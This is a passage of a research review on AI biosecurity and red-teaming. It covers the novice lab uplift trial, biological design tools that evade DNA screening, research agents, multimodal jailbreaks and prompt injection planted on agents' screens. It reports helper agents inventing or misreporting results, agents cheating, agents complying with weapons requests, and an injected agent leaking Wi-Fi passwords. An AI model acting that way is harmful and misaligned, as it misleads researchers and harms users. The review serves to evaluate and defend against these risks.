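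Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which still includes no effect and a slightly harmful one. (The main comparison has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The result suggests that models probably helped a little, and that an average gain per task of more than 2.6 times is unlikely for mid-2025 models used by people like these.

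The way participants used the models may partly explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used models more did no better at the cell task, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

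### What follows for 2026 models?

A better model might change the outcome a lot if novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, but little if they failed because they lacked practical skill.

A second analysis of the trial, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, supports the bad-advice explanation, at least in part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice in their conversations with participants. In the examples shown, a 2026 model chose the right materials and method where a 2025 model had chosen wrongly. Hong and colleagues had also noticed such mistakes in the DNA task, where far fewer people succeeded than the planners expected. Better advice could therefore remove one of the main obstacles in the sequence.

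This is a good reason not to use 5.2% as an estimate for current models. But even if a current model answers an old question correctly, participants would still have to ask the right question, trust the answer and carry it out to complete the task. Nobody has published a measurement of how often they would do so with a 2026 model.

After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only slow progress. Their median forecast for novices with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But they had overestimated the results of the first trial and may have overcorrected.

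Repeating the trial at the same size would settle the question only if the effect were large. With about 76 people in each group, a difference between 25% and 5% would be easy to detect, but one between 11% and 7% would not. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out during it. The METR article proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the faster written tests still predict anything useful. That schedule would suit models whose safeguards a developer can tighten later, but not open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

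### Practical skill and materials

Many biologists have objected that making a weapon takes both information and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing experiments and watching others do them.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that relying on tacit knowledge as an obstacle is a poor security strategy. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, the SecureBio team argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is expert argument from an organisation that campaigns on the problem, but the trial gives it some support. Five novices completed the core sequence without AI help. More than half of the internet group also succeeded at the cell task, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills normally learned from a mentor.

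The trial supports the objection in a different way. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate, simplified tasks. Participants did not have to obtain anything suspicious, set up a laboratory in secret or carry a project through from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether a novice could do any of this. The objection is therefore stronger about materials and organisation than about basic hand skills.

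The objection is less reassuring about experts, who already have many of these skills. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report in the Guardian, cites Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, as saying that AI amplifies such people's expertise instead of replacing it. The experts in that report see a more immediate risk from organisations that already have the resources to develop such weapons than from untrained individuals.

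There is some evidence that models can contribute to skilled laboratory work. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a new approach. This was legitimate work on a simple system, and it did not compare scientists with and without AI. A trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

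### What developers have concluded

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon.

In 2025, Anthropic and other developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, which participants in the laboratory trial could use. The trial did not prove that the model helped them, but only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to rule it out.

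In June 2026, Anthropic said it treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that the model has not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 conclusion a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic can treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities without anyone having observed a novice succeed with its help. It says, with some uncertainty, that its less capable Sonnet 5 gives "limited" help to people who lack the ability to develop biological or chemical weapons.

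Outsiders have checked these judgements only in part. The biological results in the Opus 4.5 card include a section on red-teaming with the US government's CAISI. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version to examine for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, relying heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten.

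METR (2026), an outside reviewer with access to unpublished material, examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. Its original review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This finding does not directly concern weapons, but it shows why a developer's summary of its own evidence is not enough.

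The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that could do more of this checking, since one of its two aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would depend on funding from two of the companies whose models most need independent testing.

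There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. The trials and tests described above all concern biology, and apparently only three experts gave feedback on how far Mythos 5.1 could help with a chemical weapon. Success in biology does not transfer directly to chemistry, because the materials, equipment and skills are different. A company that treats CB-1 as reached is therefore judging both risks together, with far more public evidence for the biological one.

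### From ability to attack

In September 2026, according to Digi24, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries sought Claude's help with potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got round the restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics and develop vaccines, so the requests alone do not show what the researchers intended.

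In 2025, police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about a toxin. It is not clear whether the answers helped them. These cases show that people try to get such help from AI, but they do not establish that AI made anyone more capable of causing harm.

There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states.

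Estimates of how laboratory skill affects the risk of an attack therefore rest on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. The forecasters would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices with models completed the core sequence, compared with 5% of those without. They expected the risk to rise by much less than the fivefold difference in success, presumably because an outbreak also depends on motive, materials and many other things a model does not supply.

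## What can go wrong when AI designs molecules or runs research?

Software that designs proteins or drug molecules produces designs rather than advice, so tests of a chat model's answers reveal little about it. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need separate policies. The best-known public tests have produced worrying designs on a computer but no working weapon. AI agents that run research can reach wrong conclusions and present them convincingly, even when no one involved intends harm.

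### Why refusal training does not fit design tools

Developers train a chat model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should turn down. This depends on users putting what they want into words. A design tool may receive only a protein's shape or a list of desired properties, and it returns a sequence or a structure. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could enter the same thing, so developers couldn't tell them apart from the input alone.

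A developer could instead try to block dangerous outputs, but would need to know which outputs are dangerous. That depends on what a molecule does in a living body, which nobody has measured for a new design. Blocking everything that resembles a known toxin would also obstruct people looking for an antidote. If the tool is open source, users can remove the block from their own copy.

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls AI-enabled biological tools "a different threat surface to LLMs" (large language models). *Risky Business*, a post from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says that early risk assessments overlook this difference and that practical safeguards are unavailable. Some tools pose more risk than others, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on those that help people design or engineer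 something biological or plan experiments, largely leaving out those that classify data or check its quality. For the riskier tools, much of the protection has to come from outside the model, through limits on who can use it and checks on anyone who tries to turn a design into physical material.

### From a computed design to a working one

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues used drug-discovery software to produce a list of molecules predicted to be toxic, which shows that software for finding medicines can also propose poisons. They made none of the molecules, so the study does not show how many would be as toxic as predicted or whether anyone could make them.

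Legitimate research gives some idea of the work that remains at this stage. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but confirming them involves costly computation and laboratory work. The paper describes a proposed drug molecule as only a starting point for clinical testing that can take a decade. Simulations can weed out poor candidates but are often too crude to replace experiments.

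The comparison with medicine exaggerates the obstacles for an attacker, because much of that decade goes into showing that a drug is safe and better than existing treatments, which an attacker does not need to do. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the substance and find out whether it worked.

People who want to make a designed protein often order the DNA that encodes it, and companies that sell DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this screening with variants of hazardous proteins they had generated with open-source design software. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, there were more than 75,000 variants, and thousands passed undetected. The researchers then helped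 develop and deploy improved screening software, which still missed a small fraction.

The variants existed only as sequences on a computer. A redesigned protein may fold wrongly or do nothing, so the number of sequences that passed screening may overstate the number of working toxins. The most relevant result is therefore for variants that were more likely to keep the original protein's function, and Wittmann and colleagues report that the repair greatly improved detection of those. Even so, if the repaired software missed only 1% of 75,000 variants, 750 sequences would pass, and finding out which of them worked would require laboratory tests.

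The screening software looks for known proteins of concern. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said a major future challenge is to predict which newly created proteins would be dangerous. This test started from known hazards, so it cannot measure how well screening would detect dangerous new proteins.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the tools themselves. Their Global Risk Index scores tools on how useful their abilities would be for misuse, how mature they are and how easily people can obtain them, according to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. The index is even further from demonstrating a working weapon than the other two studies, because a tool can score highly even if nobody has designed anything harmful with it.

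The index also omits the names of the tools that reached its final assessment. This is sensible, since attackers could use a public ranking to find the most useful software, but it makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows up on this work. Such ratings can help a red team choose which tools to test first, but they cannot replace the tests.

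### Refusing the whole, doing the parts

A research agent can operate design tools for a user, who has to state the request in words. This gives the model a chance to refuse, and a chat model that receives the whole request may recognise its purpose. But an agent divides the request into steps, such as searching the literature, comparing sequences and drafting a plan. If the model assesses each step separately, it may find nothing wrong with any of them and so fail to refuse.

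*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for this concern. It catalogues 22 techniques for misusing AI in biology and also reports two experiments. In one, the researchers gave two biology agents and three chat models requests from ten misuse-related categories.

| System | Kind | Refused | Gave abstract steps | Outlined a process that looked usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
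| Biomni | Agent | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| K-Dense Analyst | Agent | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | Chat model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chat model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 | Chat model | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The contrast is striking, but it does not show that dividing up the task caused it. Provatas and colleagues did not compare agents and chat models built on the same underlying model, so the agents may have used more permissive models or lacked safety instructions. The researchers used the public web versions and could not see how the agents worked internally. They acknowledge that they did not test the task-splitting explanation.

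The choice of requests may also have affected the results. The researchers drafted them with substantial help from Biomni, K-Dense and Grok, then edited them by hand. These three systems complied most often, perhaps because they had suggested wording that they would accept. Nobody tested any of the answers in a laboratory, and half of the agents' answers contained only abstract steps.

The other experiment did use a single model, Biomni-R0. On its own, the model correctly answered 74.6% of the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. Inside the Biomni agent, it answered 78.5% correctly. The agent corrected nearly half of the model's wrong answers, or about 12% of all questions. Since the overall gain was only 3.9 percentage points, the agent must also have replaced correct answers with wrong ones on about 8% of all questions.

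The agent could search the web, which may account for some of the gain. This experiment measured knowledge rather than willingness to comply, so it does not show whether the model would refuse less often inside an agent. To find out, a tester would need to give the same harmful requests to the model on its own and inside an agent, with the same safety instructions both times. The tester could then repeat the agent test while showing the model the overall goal at every step. If refusals returned, that would be good evidence that splitting the task had hidden its purpose.

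Provatas and colleagues recommend reviewing an agent's plans and its choice of tools for biological risks, as well as training the model to refuse. This is worth doing whatever caused the difference, because neither agent refused any request.

### Weapons requests in DTap's research tasks

Chen and colleagues' DTap platform also has tasks for research agents. Its attacks in this field all concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As in the platform's other fields, the attacks are either planted instructions or requests from a malicious user, which may be plain or reworked.

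| Harness and model | Success with planted instructions | Success with plain requests | Success with reworked requests | Ordinary research tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 15.9% | 19.7% | 100.0% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 16.2% | 30.2% | 45.4% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 27.5% | 54.1% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 17.3% | 30.6% | 55.8% | 30.0% |
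| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 34.3% | 58.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 37.7% | 63.2% | 94.5% |

Plainly worded malicious requests almost always failed in most other fields, so the research results are an exception. The agents may not have recognised the research requests as harmful, because questions about dangerous microbes or chemicals are often a normal part of science. Another possible reason is that some requests were milder than their labels suggest. A specialist would have to read the agents' answers to judge how much they would help an attacker.

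Planted instructions succeeded much less often in research than elsewhere on the platform. Against Gemini 3 Pro, for example, they succeeded 16.2% of the time in research and 55.7% across all fields. Developers have trained models heavily against weapons content, and a demand for it may look out of place in a literature search. But the low rates do not show that research agents resist attacks in general, because an attacker who wanted an agent to believe a false result would not need to mention weapons.

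### Invented sources and unsafe advice

Agents also produce false science when nobody is attacking them. On DTap's ordinary tasks, GPT-OSS-120B tended to make up the identification numbers of research papers, and it completed none of the tasks that involved finding related papers or writing a paper with citations.

A made-up number is fairly easy to catch because a reader can look it up, but it is harder to notice that a real paper does not support the claim it is cited for. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that compile long reports from many sources, cites a 2023 study in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by AI search engines. Those systems are now old, but the finding shows that text with neat references can still contain many unsupported sentences.

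Accurate citations can also make a false one more believable. If an agent cites a planted fake paper among 49 sound sources, a reader who checks five of the 50 at random has a 90% chance of missing it. When a link does not open, the reader cannot tell whether the agent invented the source, its owner deleted it, or the website showed the agent a page that people cannot see. Testers can tell these cases apart if they keep a copy of everything the agent read.

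Bad laboratory advice can hurt someone before any result is published. LabSafety Bench tests whether language models recognise laboratory hazards, using multiple-choice questions and realistic scenarios. Some mistakes are far more dangerous than others, so an average score can mislead. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly may still have missed the one about mixing two kinds of waste that react violently. A written test also cannot show whether the person using the advice would notice an error, and a student who asked the model for guidance may be the least likely to.

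### Two papers that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of complete research projects, though it covers AI research rather than laboratory work. The team gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

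The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing rented computers that kept crashing, but their scientific judgement was poor. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model was receiving unfamiliar data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

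This kind of error is hard for a casual reader to notice, because the experiments were real and the agent described them honestly. Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' records and code and found no evidence that the final papers hid or misrepresented data. The agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers' work, caught it each time. An agent without that instruction might have missed some of these errors.

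AI reviews were less useful. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The test also required the agents to produce a paper, so they could not report that they had failed to answer the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the fault lay only in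 OpenClaw or in one model, though later models may do better.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) deliberately places AI scientists in situations that could lead them into misconduct, and records flawed methods as well as outright failures. Such tests help to find dishonest behaviour that two ordinary projects might never provoke.

### Why a second opinion has to be independent

Publishing an agent's code does not let others verify everything it claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Without a full record, a reader cannot tell whether the agent ran one analysis or picked the best of many. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, it has a 64% chance of getting at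 least one result that looks significant at the usual 5% level.

Using another language model as a judge may not make up for missing expertise. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones. GPT-4 is old, but the result shows why testers should compare an automatic judge with specialists before relying on it. Physical experiments can also leave a result in doubt. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised questions about whether it had identified them correctly. Spotting such problems takes someone who can interpret the measurements.

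A proof-checking program can verify a formal mathematical proof even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. Most laboratory claims can't be checked this way, so an independent check means repeating the experiment or having another specialist analyse the original data. Asking the model to review its own report is a much weaker check, because it may repeat the mistake.

Automated checks can still reduce people's work. *ResearchGym* (2026) used GPT-5 to inspect 46 runs by research agents for cheating, and people reviewed its verdicts. The paper reports that GPT-5 correctly flagged cheating, but the paper's account of the errors is unclear. It reports a high rate of false negatives, yet describes them as harmless runs marked for review, which would be false alarms. The difference matters because a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, while missed cheating leaves a false result in place.

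### Is an honest mistake a red-team matter?

One view is that wrong answers are a quality problem. Every research system makes mistakes, and a red team that reported all of them would have little time left to test for attacks. Ordinary testing also measures an agent's error rate better, because it can use a representative sample of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues mostly attribute the failures they saw to a lack of research ability. They list only two other behaviours as relevant to safety: the helpers' false reports, and an access token that one agent left in its code repository.

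The opposing view is that red-teaming should also cover accidental harm, because a bad protocol hurts people just as much when nobody intended it to. The 2023 American definition of red-teaming covered undesirable behaviour as well as misuse. Users of research agents tend to ask about things they do not already know, which makes it hard for them to catch mistakes. An average error rate may not reveal the rare circumstances in which an agent gives dangerous advice, so testers have to look for them deliberately.

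Both views are right about part of the work. Quality testers should measure how often an agent cites the wrong paper, while a red team should find out what the agent does when the data file is empty, two sources disagree about a safe dose, or an experiment fails an hour before the deadline. If the agent reports a result from an experiment it never ran, the red team should treat that as a serious finding, even if the result happens to be correct.

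## Do images and sound get past safeguards built for text?

Images and sound sometimes get past safeguards built for text, but they do not reliably make an attack stronger. In the most closely matched comparison from 2026, attacks with an image succeeded slightly less often than the same attacks in words alone. Still, some models comply with a request in a picture that they would refuse in writing, and a filter that checks only typed text misses whatever an image or a recording adds.

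### How a model takes in a picture or a sound

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers. A multimodal model must also turn images into numbers that it can combine with those for text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes three stages. An encoder, a network specialised for one medium, converts each input X into a representation Z = E(X). A fusion step combines the text and image representations into a joint one. The rest of the model uses this joint representation to produce an answer.

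Safety training based mostly on written examples may not cover every input that reaches the joint representation. A picture of a sentence and the same sentence typed out produce different numbers. If the picture's numbers are close enough to the text's for the model to understand the request, but not close enough to trigger a refusal, the model may comply. Encoders can also have their own weaknesses. Jain and colleagues note that developers often train them first on large collections of a single medium, so images manipulated to fool an ordinary image classifier can also fool the encoder.

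Whether an attack that puts text in a picture succeeds also depends on how well the model reads that text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) links the success of such attacks to how closely a model's representation of the picture matches its representation of the same words as text. A model that reads pictures better may therefore be easier to attack this way, unless it also gets better at refusing harmful requests in pictures.

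### Three kinds of attack

In the simplest attack, the attacker presents harmful text as an image or a spoken recording. A developer can counter this by extracting the words and running them through the usual text filter.

Another kind of attack adds computed noise to an image. The attacker calculates a small change that makes a chosen output more likely, and limits the change to each pixel so that people are unlikely to notice it. The most direct calculation requires access to the model's internals, which anyone has for an open-weight model. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two early demonstrations from 2023. Bailey and colleagues computed images that made models produce harmful content even though the accompanying text seemed innocent, and Qi and colleagues searched for one image that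 could jailbreak multiple targets. Extracting text from the image does not help against this attack, because the noise contains no words.

In the remaining kind, the harmful meaning appears only when the model combines the inputs. For example, a user sends a photograph of a stranger's house and asks when it is usually empty. Each input is harmless on its own, so filters that check the photograph and the question separately would let both through.

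### Does the picture itself add anything?

To find out, a tester has to keep the request and the attack strategy the same and change only the medium. Zhao and colleagues came close to this while testing their own attack. They gave five models 350 harmful requests with no attack strategy, then used FigStep, an earlier method that shows the request as a picture of text.

| Model | Success with plain requests | Success with FigStep |
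|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 33.4% | 83.1% |
| InternVL-3.5 | 16.0% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| VLGuard | 30.0% | 7.7% |

These models responded very differently, though none of them is current. The picture more than doubled the success rate against LLaVA and made little difference to GPT-5. VLGuard, a version of an older LLaVA model with additional safety training on images and text, resisted the pictures better than the plain requests. This suggests that developers can train models to extend their refusals to pictures. The comparison isn't exact, because FigStep also needs written text alongside the picture.

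Zhao and colleagues also tested the text and image parts of their attack separately and together, using 50 requests about illegal activities on GPT-5. The success rate was 8% with neither part, 24% with only the image part, 94% with only the text part and 100% with both. Adding the image part to the text part therefore produced only three more successes. However, the test put the image part at a disadvantage, because the image-only attack left the harmful request in the typed text, where GPT-5's filter could easily catch it.

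*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-matched comparison. Each of its 363 scenarios had a text-only version and a version with an image, both using the same attack strategy. The researchers tested every version on four models in English and Mexican Spanish, and nine native speakers of each language rated the replies for harm. Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with text alone and 24.4% with an image, and the statistical analysis showed no credible overall effect of including an image.

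This design isolates the effect of adding an image, but in 211 of the 363 scenarios the image was harmless and the harmful request stayed in the typed text. Another 89 put text inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. The average across all scenarios could hide a strong effect in either of these smaller groups.

The average also hides differences between models. An earlier study used the same scenarios in English on the previous generation of models, so the two sets of results can be compared.

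| Older and newer model | Success with text alone | Success with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 14.3%, then 11.6% | 7.0%, then 10.9% |
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 30.1%, then 17.7% | 8.4%, then 18.6% |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Qwen Omni | 31.9%, then 30.5% | 45.4%, then 31.9% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Pixtral Large | 63.6%, then 55.4% | 61.2%, then 45.5% |

Adding an image made attacks much less successful on GPT-4o but more successful on Qwen VL Plus. In the newer generation, adding an image made a clear difference only for Pixtral Large, which resisted those attacks better. GPT-5 resisted text attacks better than GPT-4o did, but image attacks succeeded on it more than twice as often as on GPT-4o. Ford and colleagues report that the overall attack success rate for OpenAI's models fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the newer figure includes Spanish, and the rate in English alone was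 18.1%.

Attacks that relied on wording, such as role play, worked less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful pictures with harmless captions worked better. Ford and colleagues argue that this is because safety training teaches models to recognise manipulative wording mainly in English. That explanation doesn't fit well, because such models should be easier to manipulate in Spanish. They also advise testers not to assume that a ranking of models in English holds in other languages. This is more convincing, because Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish.

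Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, report much higher success rates than Ford and colleagues, using a large collection of published attacks on 20 models. The average across all 20 was 49.14%, with models ranging from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The abstract instead says that leading models have average rates "as high as 49.14%". The two studies also defined success differently. OpenRT counted only replies with the highest of five harm scores, while Ford and colleagues counted anything above the lowest, including "mildly harmful".

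OpenRT does not isolate the effect of images. Wang and colleagues class only ten of the 20 models as multimodal, and only nine of the 35 attacks they report for those ten use images. Averaging their published results for the ten models gives a success rate of 39% for the image attacks and 45% for the text attacks. But the attacks also differ in strategy, and some allow many more attempts than others. Average success rates for individual image attacks ranged from 11% to 77%, so the strategy matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual inputs "frequently bypass" safeguards built for text, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

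### Spoken words and other sounds

There is less research on sound than on images. Of the 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio.

In *ARENA*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker for models that accept both audio and text. For each of 520 harmful goals, it writes a question that seems safe on its own and creates speech or another sound to supply the missing context. If the attack fails, it can revise the question or the sound up to 30 times. A separate model then judges the final version once. An attack counts as a success only if the typed question looks safe and the harmful answer draws on the audio.

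ARENA succeeded on 87.9% of the goals against Audio Flamingo 3, 75.4% against GPT-Audio, 71.5% against Qwen2-Audio and 68.1% against MiMo-Audio. Without revisions, its success rate was 23% to 30%, so most of its success came from repeated attempts.

The study therefore does not separate the effect of sound from the effect of a persistent attacker. A control would replace each recording with a transcript or written description and allow the same number of revisions. A test by He and colleagues came closer. It kept the question and the description of the sound fixed and generated several recordings from them. On MiMo-Audio, success rose from 49% with one recording to 85% with up to 16. Different recordings of the same event can evidently lead to different answers, but the extra tries could explain the whole increase. If each recording had an independent 49% chance of success, three recordings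 would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

ARENA provides stronger evidence about filters. It trained its typed questions to pass the text filter, and they passed in 96% to 100% of cases, so a service that checked only typed text would have stopped very few of these attacks.

### Does an extra medium make a model weaker?

The best argument that images and sound add risk is that attackers can choose which format to use. Image attacks may work less often than text attacks on average and still add risk if they succeed where text attacks fail. Ford and colleagues report success rates of 26.0% and 24.4% for the two versions of their scenarios. If the same scenarios succeeded in both versions, an attacker who tried both would succeed about 26% of the time. If no scenario succeeded in both, the rate would be about 50%. The published averages do not show which is closer to the truth.

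In OpenRT, ten of the 26 text attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never worked, but one image attack succeeded 75% of the time, slightly more often than the best text attack. A developer that tested Haiku with only the weaker text attacks would have missed a serious weakness. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, with image attacks succeeding 15% of the time on average and text attacks 26%.

Images might even help defend a model. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, presumably so that the model is less likely to treat the text as an instruction. The study tests this with injections written for text, the same injections shown as images, and new ones optimised for images. The last group is essential because an attacker who knows about the defence will design attacks for images.

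An extra medium, such as images, creates a weakness when the developer has not extended the safeguards to it. The results for VLGuard suggest that developers can extend them, so images do not always weaken models.

### Instructions on an agent's screen

A computer-use agent that works from screenshots processes images even if its user never sends one. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes how, at each step, the model receives its instructions, a record of its earlier actions and a screenshot of the current page, then chooses the next action, such as clicking a button. Anyone who can post a comment on that page can therefore plant an instruction in the screenshot.

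Users can't be expected to spot these instructions. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of phone agents, found that models can read text that is practically invisible to people. Appearance seems to matter less than wording. *EVA* (2025) varied the size, position and colour of planted text on two older models. Once the text was visible, its wording mainly determined whether the attack succeeded. *MIRAGE* (2026) similarly found that the realism of a planted message did not predict its success. All five phone agents in that study were vulnerable, but it tested only one action on one screenshot. It also did not measure how often agents made mistakes on clean screens, so some of the successes may have been ordinary errors.

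In one example from the DTap platform, Chen and colleagues hid text in an image, and the agent that read it sent saved Wi-Fi passwords to the attacker. Their main results group attacks by where the injection enters and do not give a separate success rate for images. Injections in the environment as a whole, which includes emails and web pages, succeeded 19.7% of the time against Claude Code and 26.7% against Google's kit. Injections in tool descriptions succeeded more often, at 31.4% and 63.4% respectively.

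Human testers still contribute to this work. For DTap, experts designed the malicious goals and reviewed the automated attacks. For *Render Before Reading*, seven specialists spent 144 hours testing 2,894 injection strategies, as either text or images, for about $20,000. Of these strategies, 386 worked on at least one model, about one for every 22 minutes of testing. The researchers then combined the human and automated successes, which makes sense because people and automated methods may each find attacks that the other misses. People can also judge whether a real user would notice something odd on the screen, which a program that checks only the agent's actions cannot do.

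An agent that starts to follow a planted instruction may still fail to carry it out. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed small visual patches on the screens of computer-use agents in 600 cases. The patches produced the model output the attacker wanted 84.5% of the time, but had the intended effect on the computer in only 20.3% of cases. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), browser agents given written warnings attempted the injected task in 97% to 98% of runs and completed it in 35% to 38%. As with harmful requests from users, the completion rate is the better measure of immediate harm.

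Those warnings hardly helped. Computer-use agents clicked first on a malicious pop-up on 71.8% of test pages without a defence, and on 62.4% to 75.6% with one of three written warnings. In Reflection's tests of open-weight models, by contrast, a short written policy had sharply reduced how often the models followed a fixed text injection. Four specialised defences cut the rate of first clicks on pop-ups to between 0% and 7.3%. But the defences tested were generally less effective on the study's own attack pages, so a benchmark of obvious pop-ups overstates how well they work.

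### Robots

A jailbreak can have physical consequences when a model controls a robot. In October 2024, Robey and colleagues reported jailbreaking robots controlled by language models, including a robot dog, and getting them to carry out harmful tasks. The attacks used text, so they are not evidence that a camera or microphone makes a robot easier to attack.

Vision-language-action models are harder to test. They turn camera images and a command directly into movements, so there may be no written reply for testers to check for a refusal or for a text filter to screen. Outsiders could also try to influence a robot running such a model without giving it a command, for instance by placing a sign in view of its camera.

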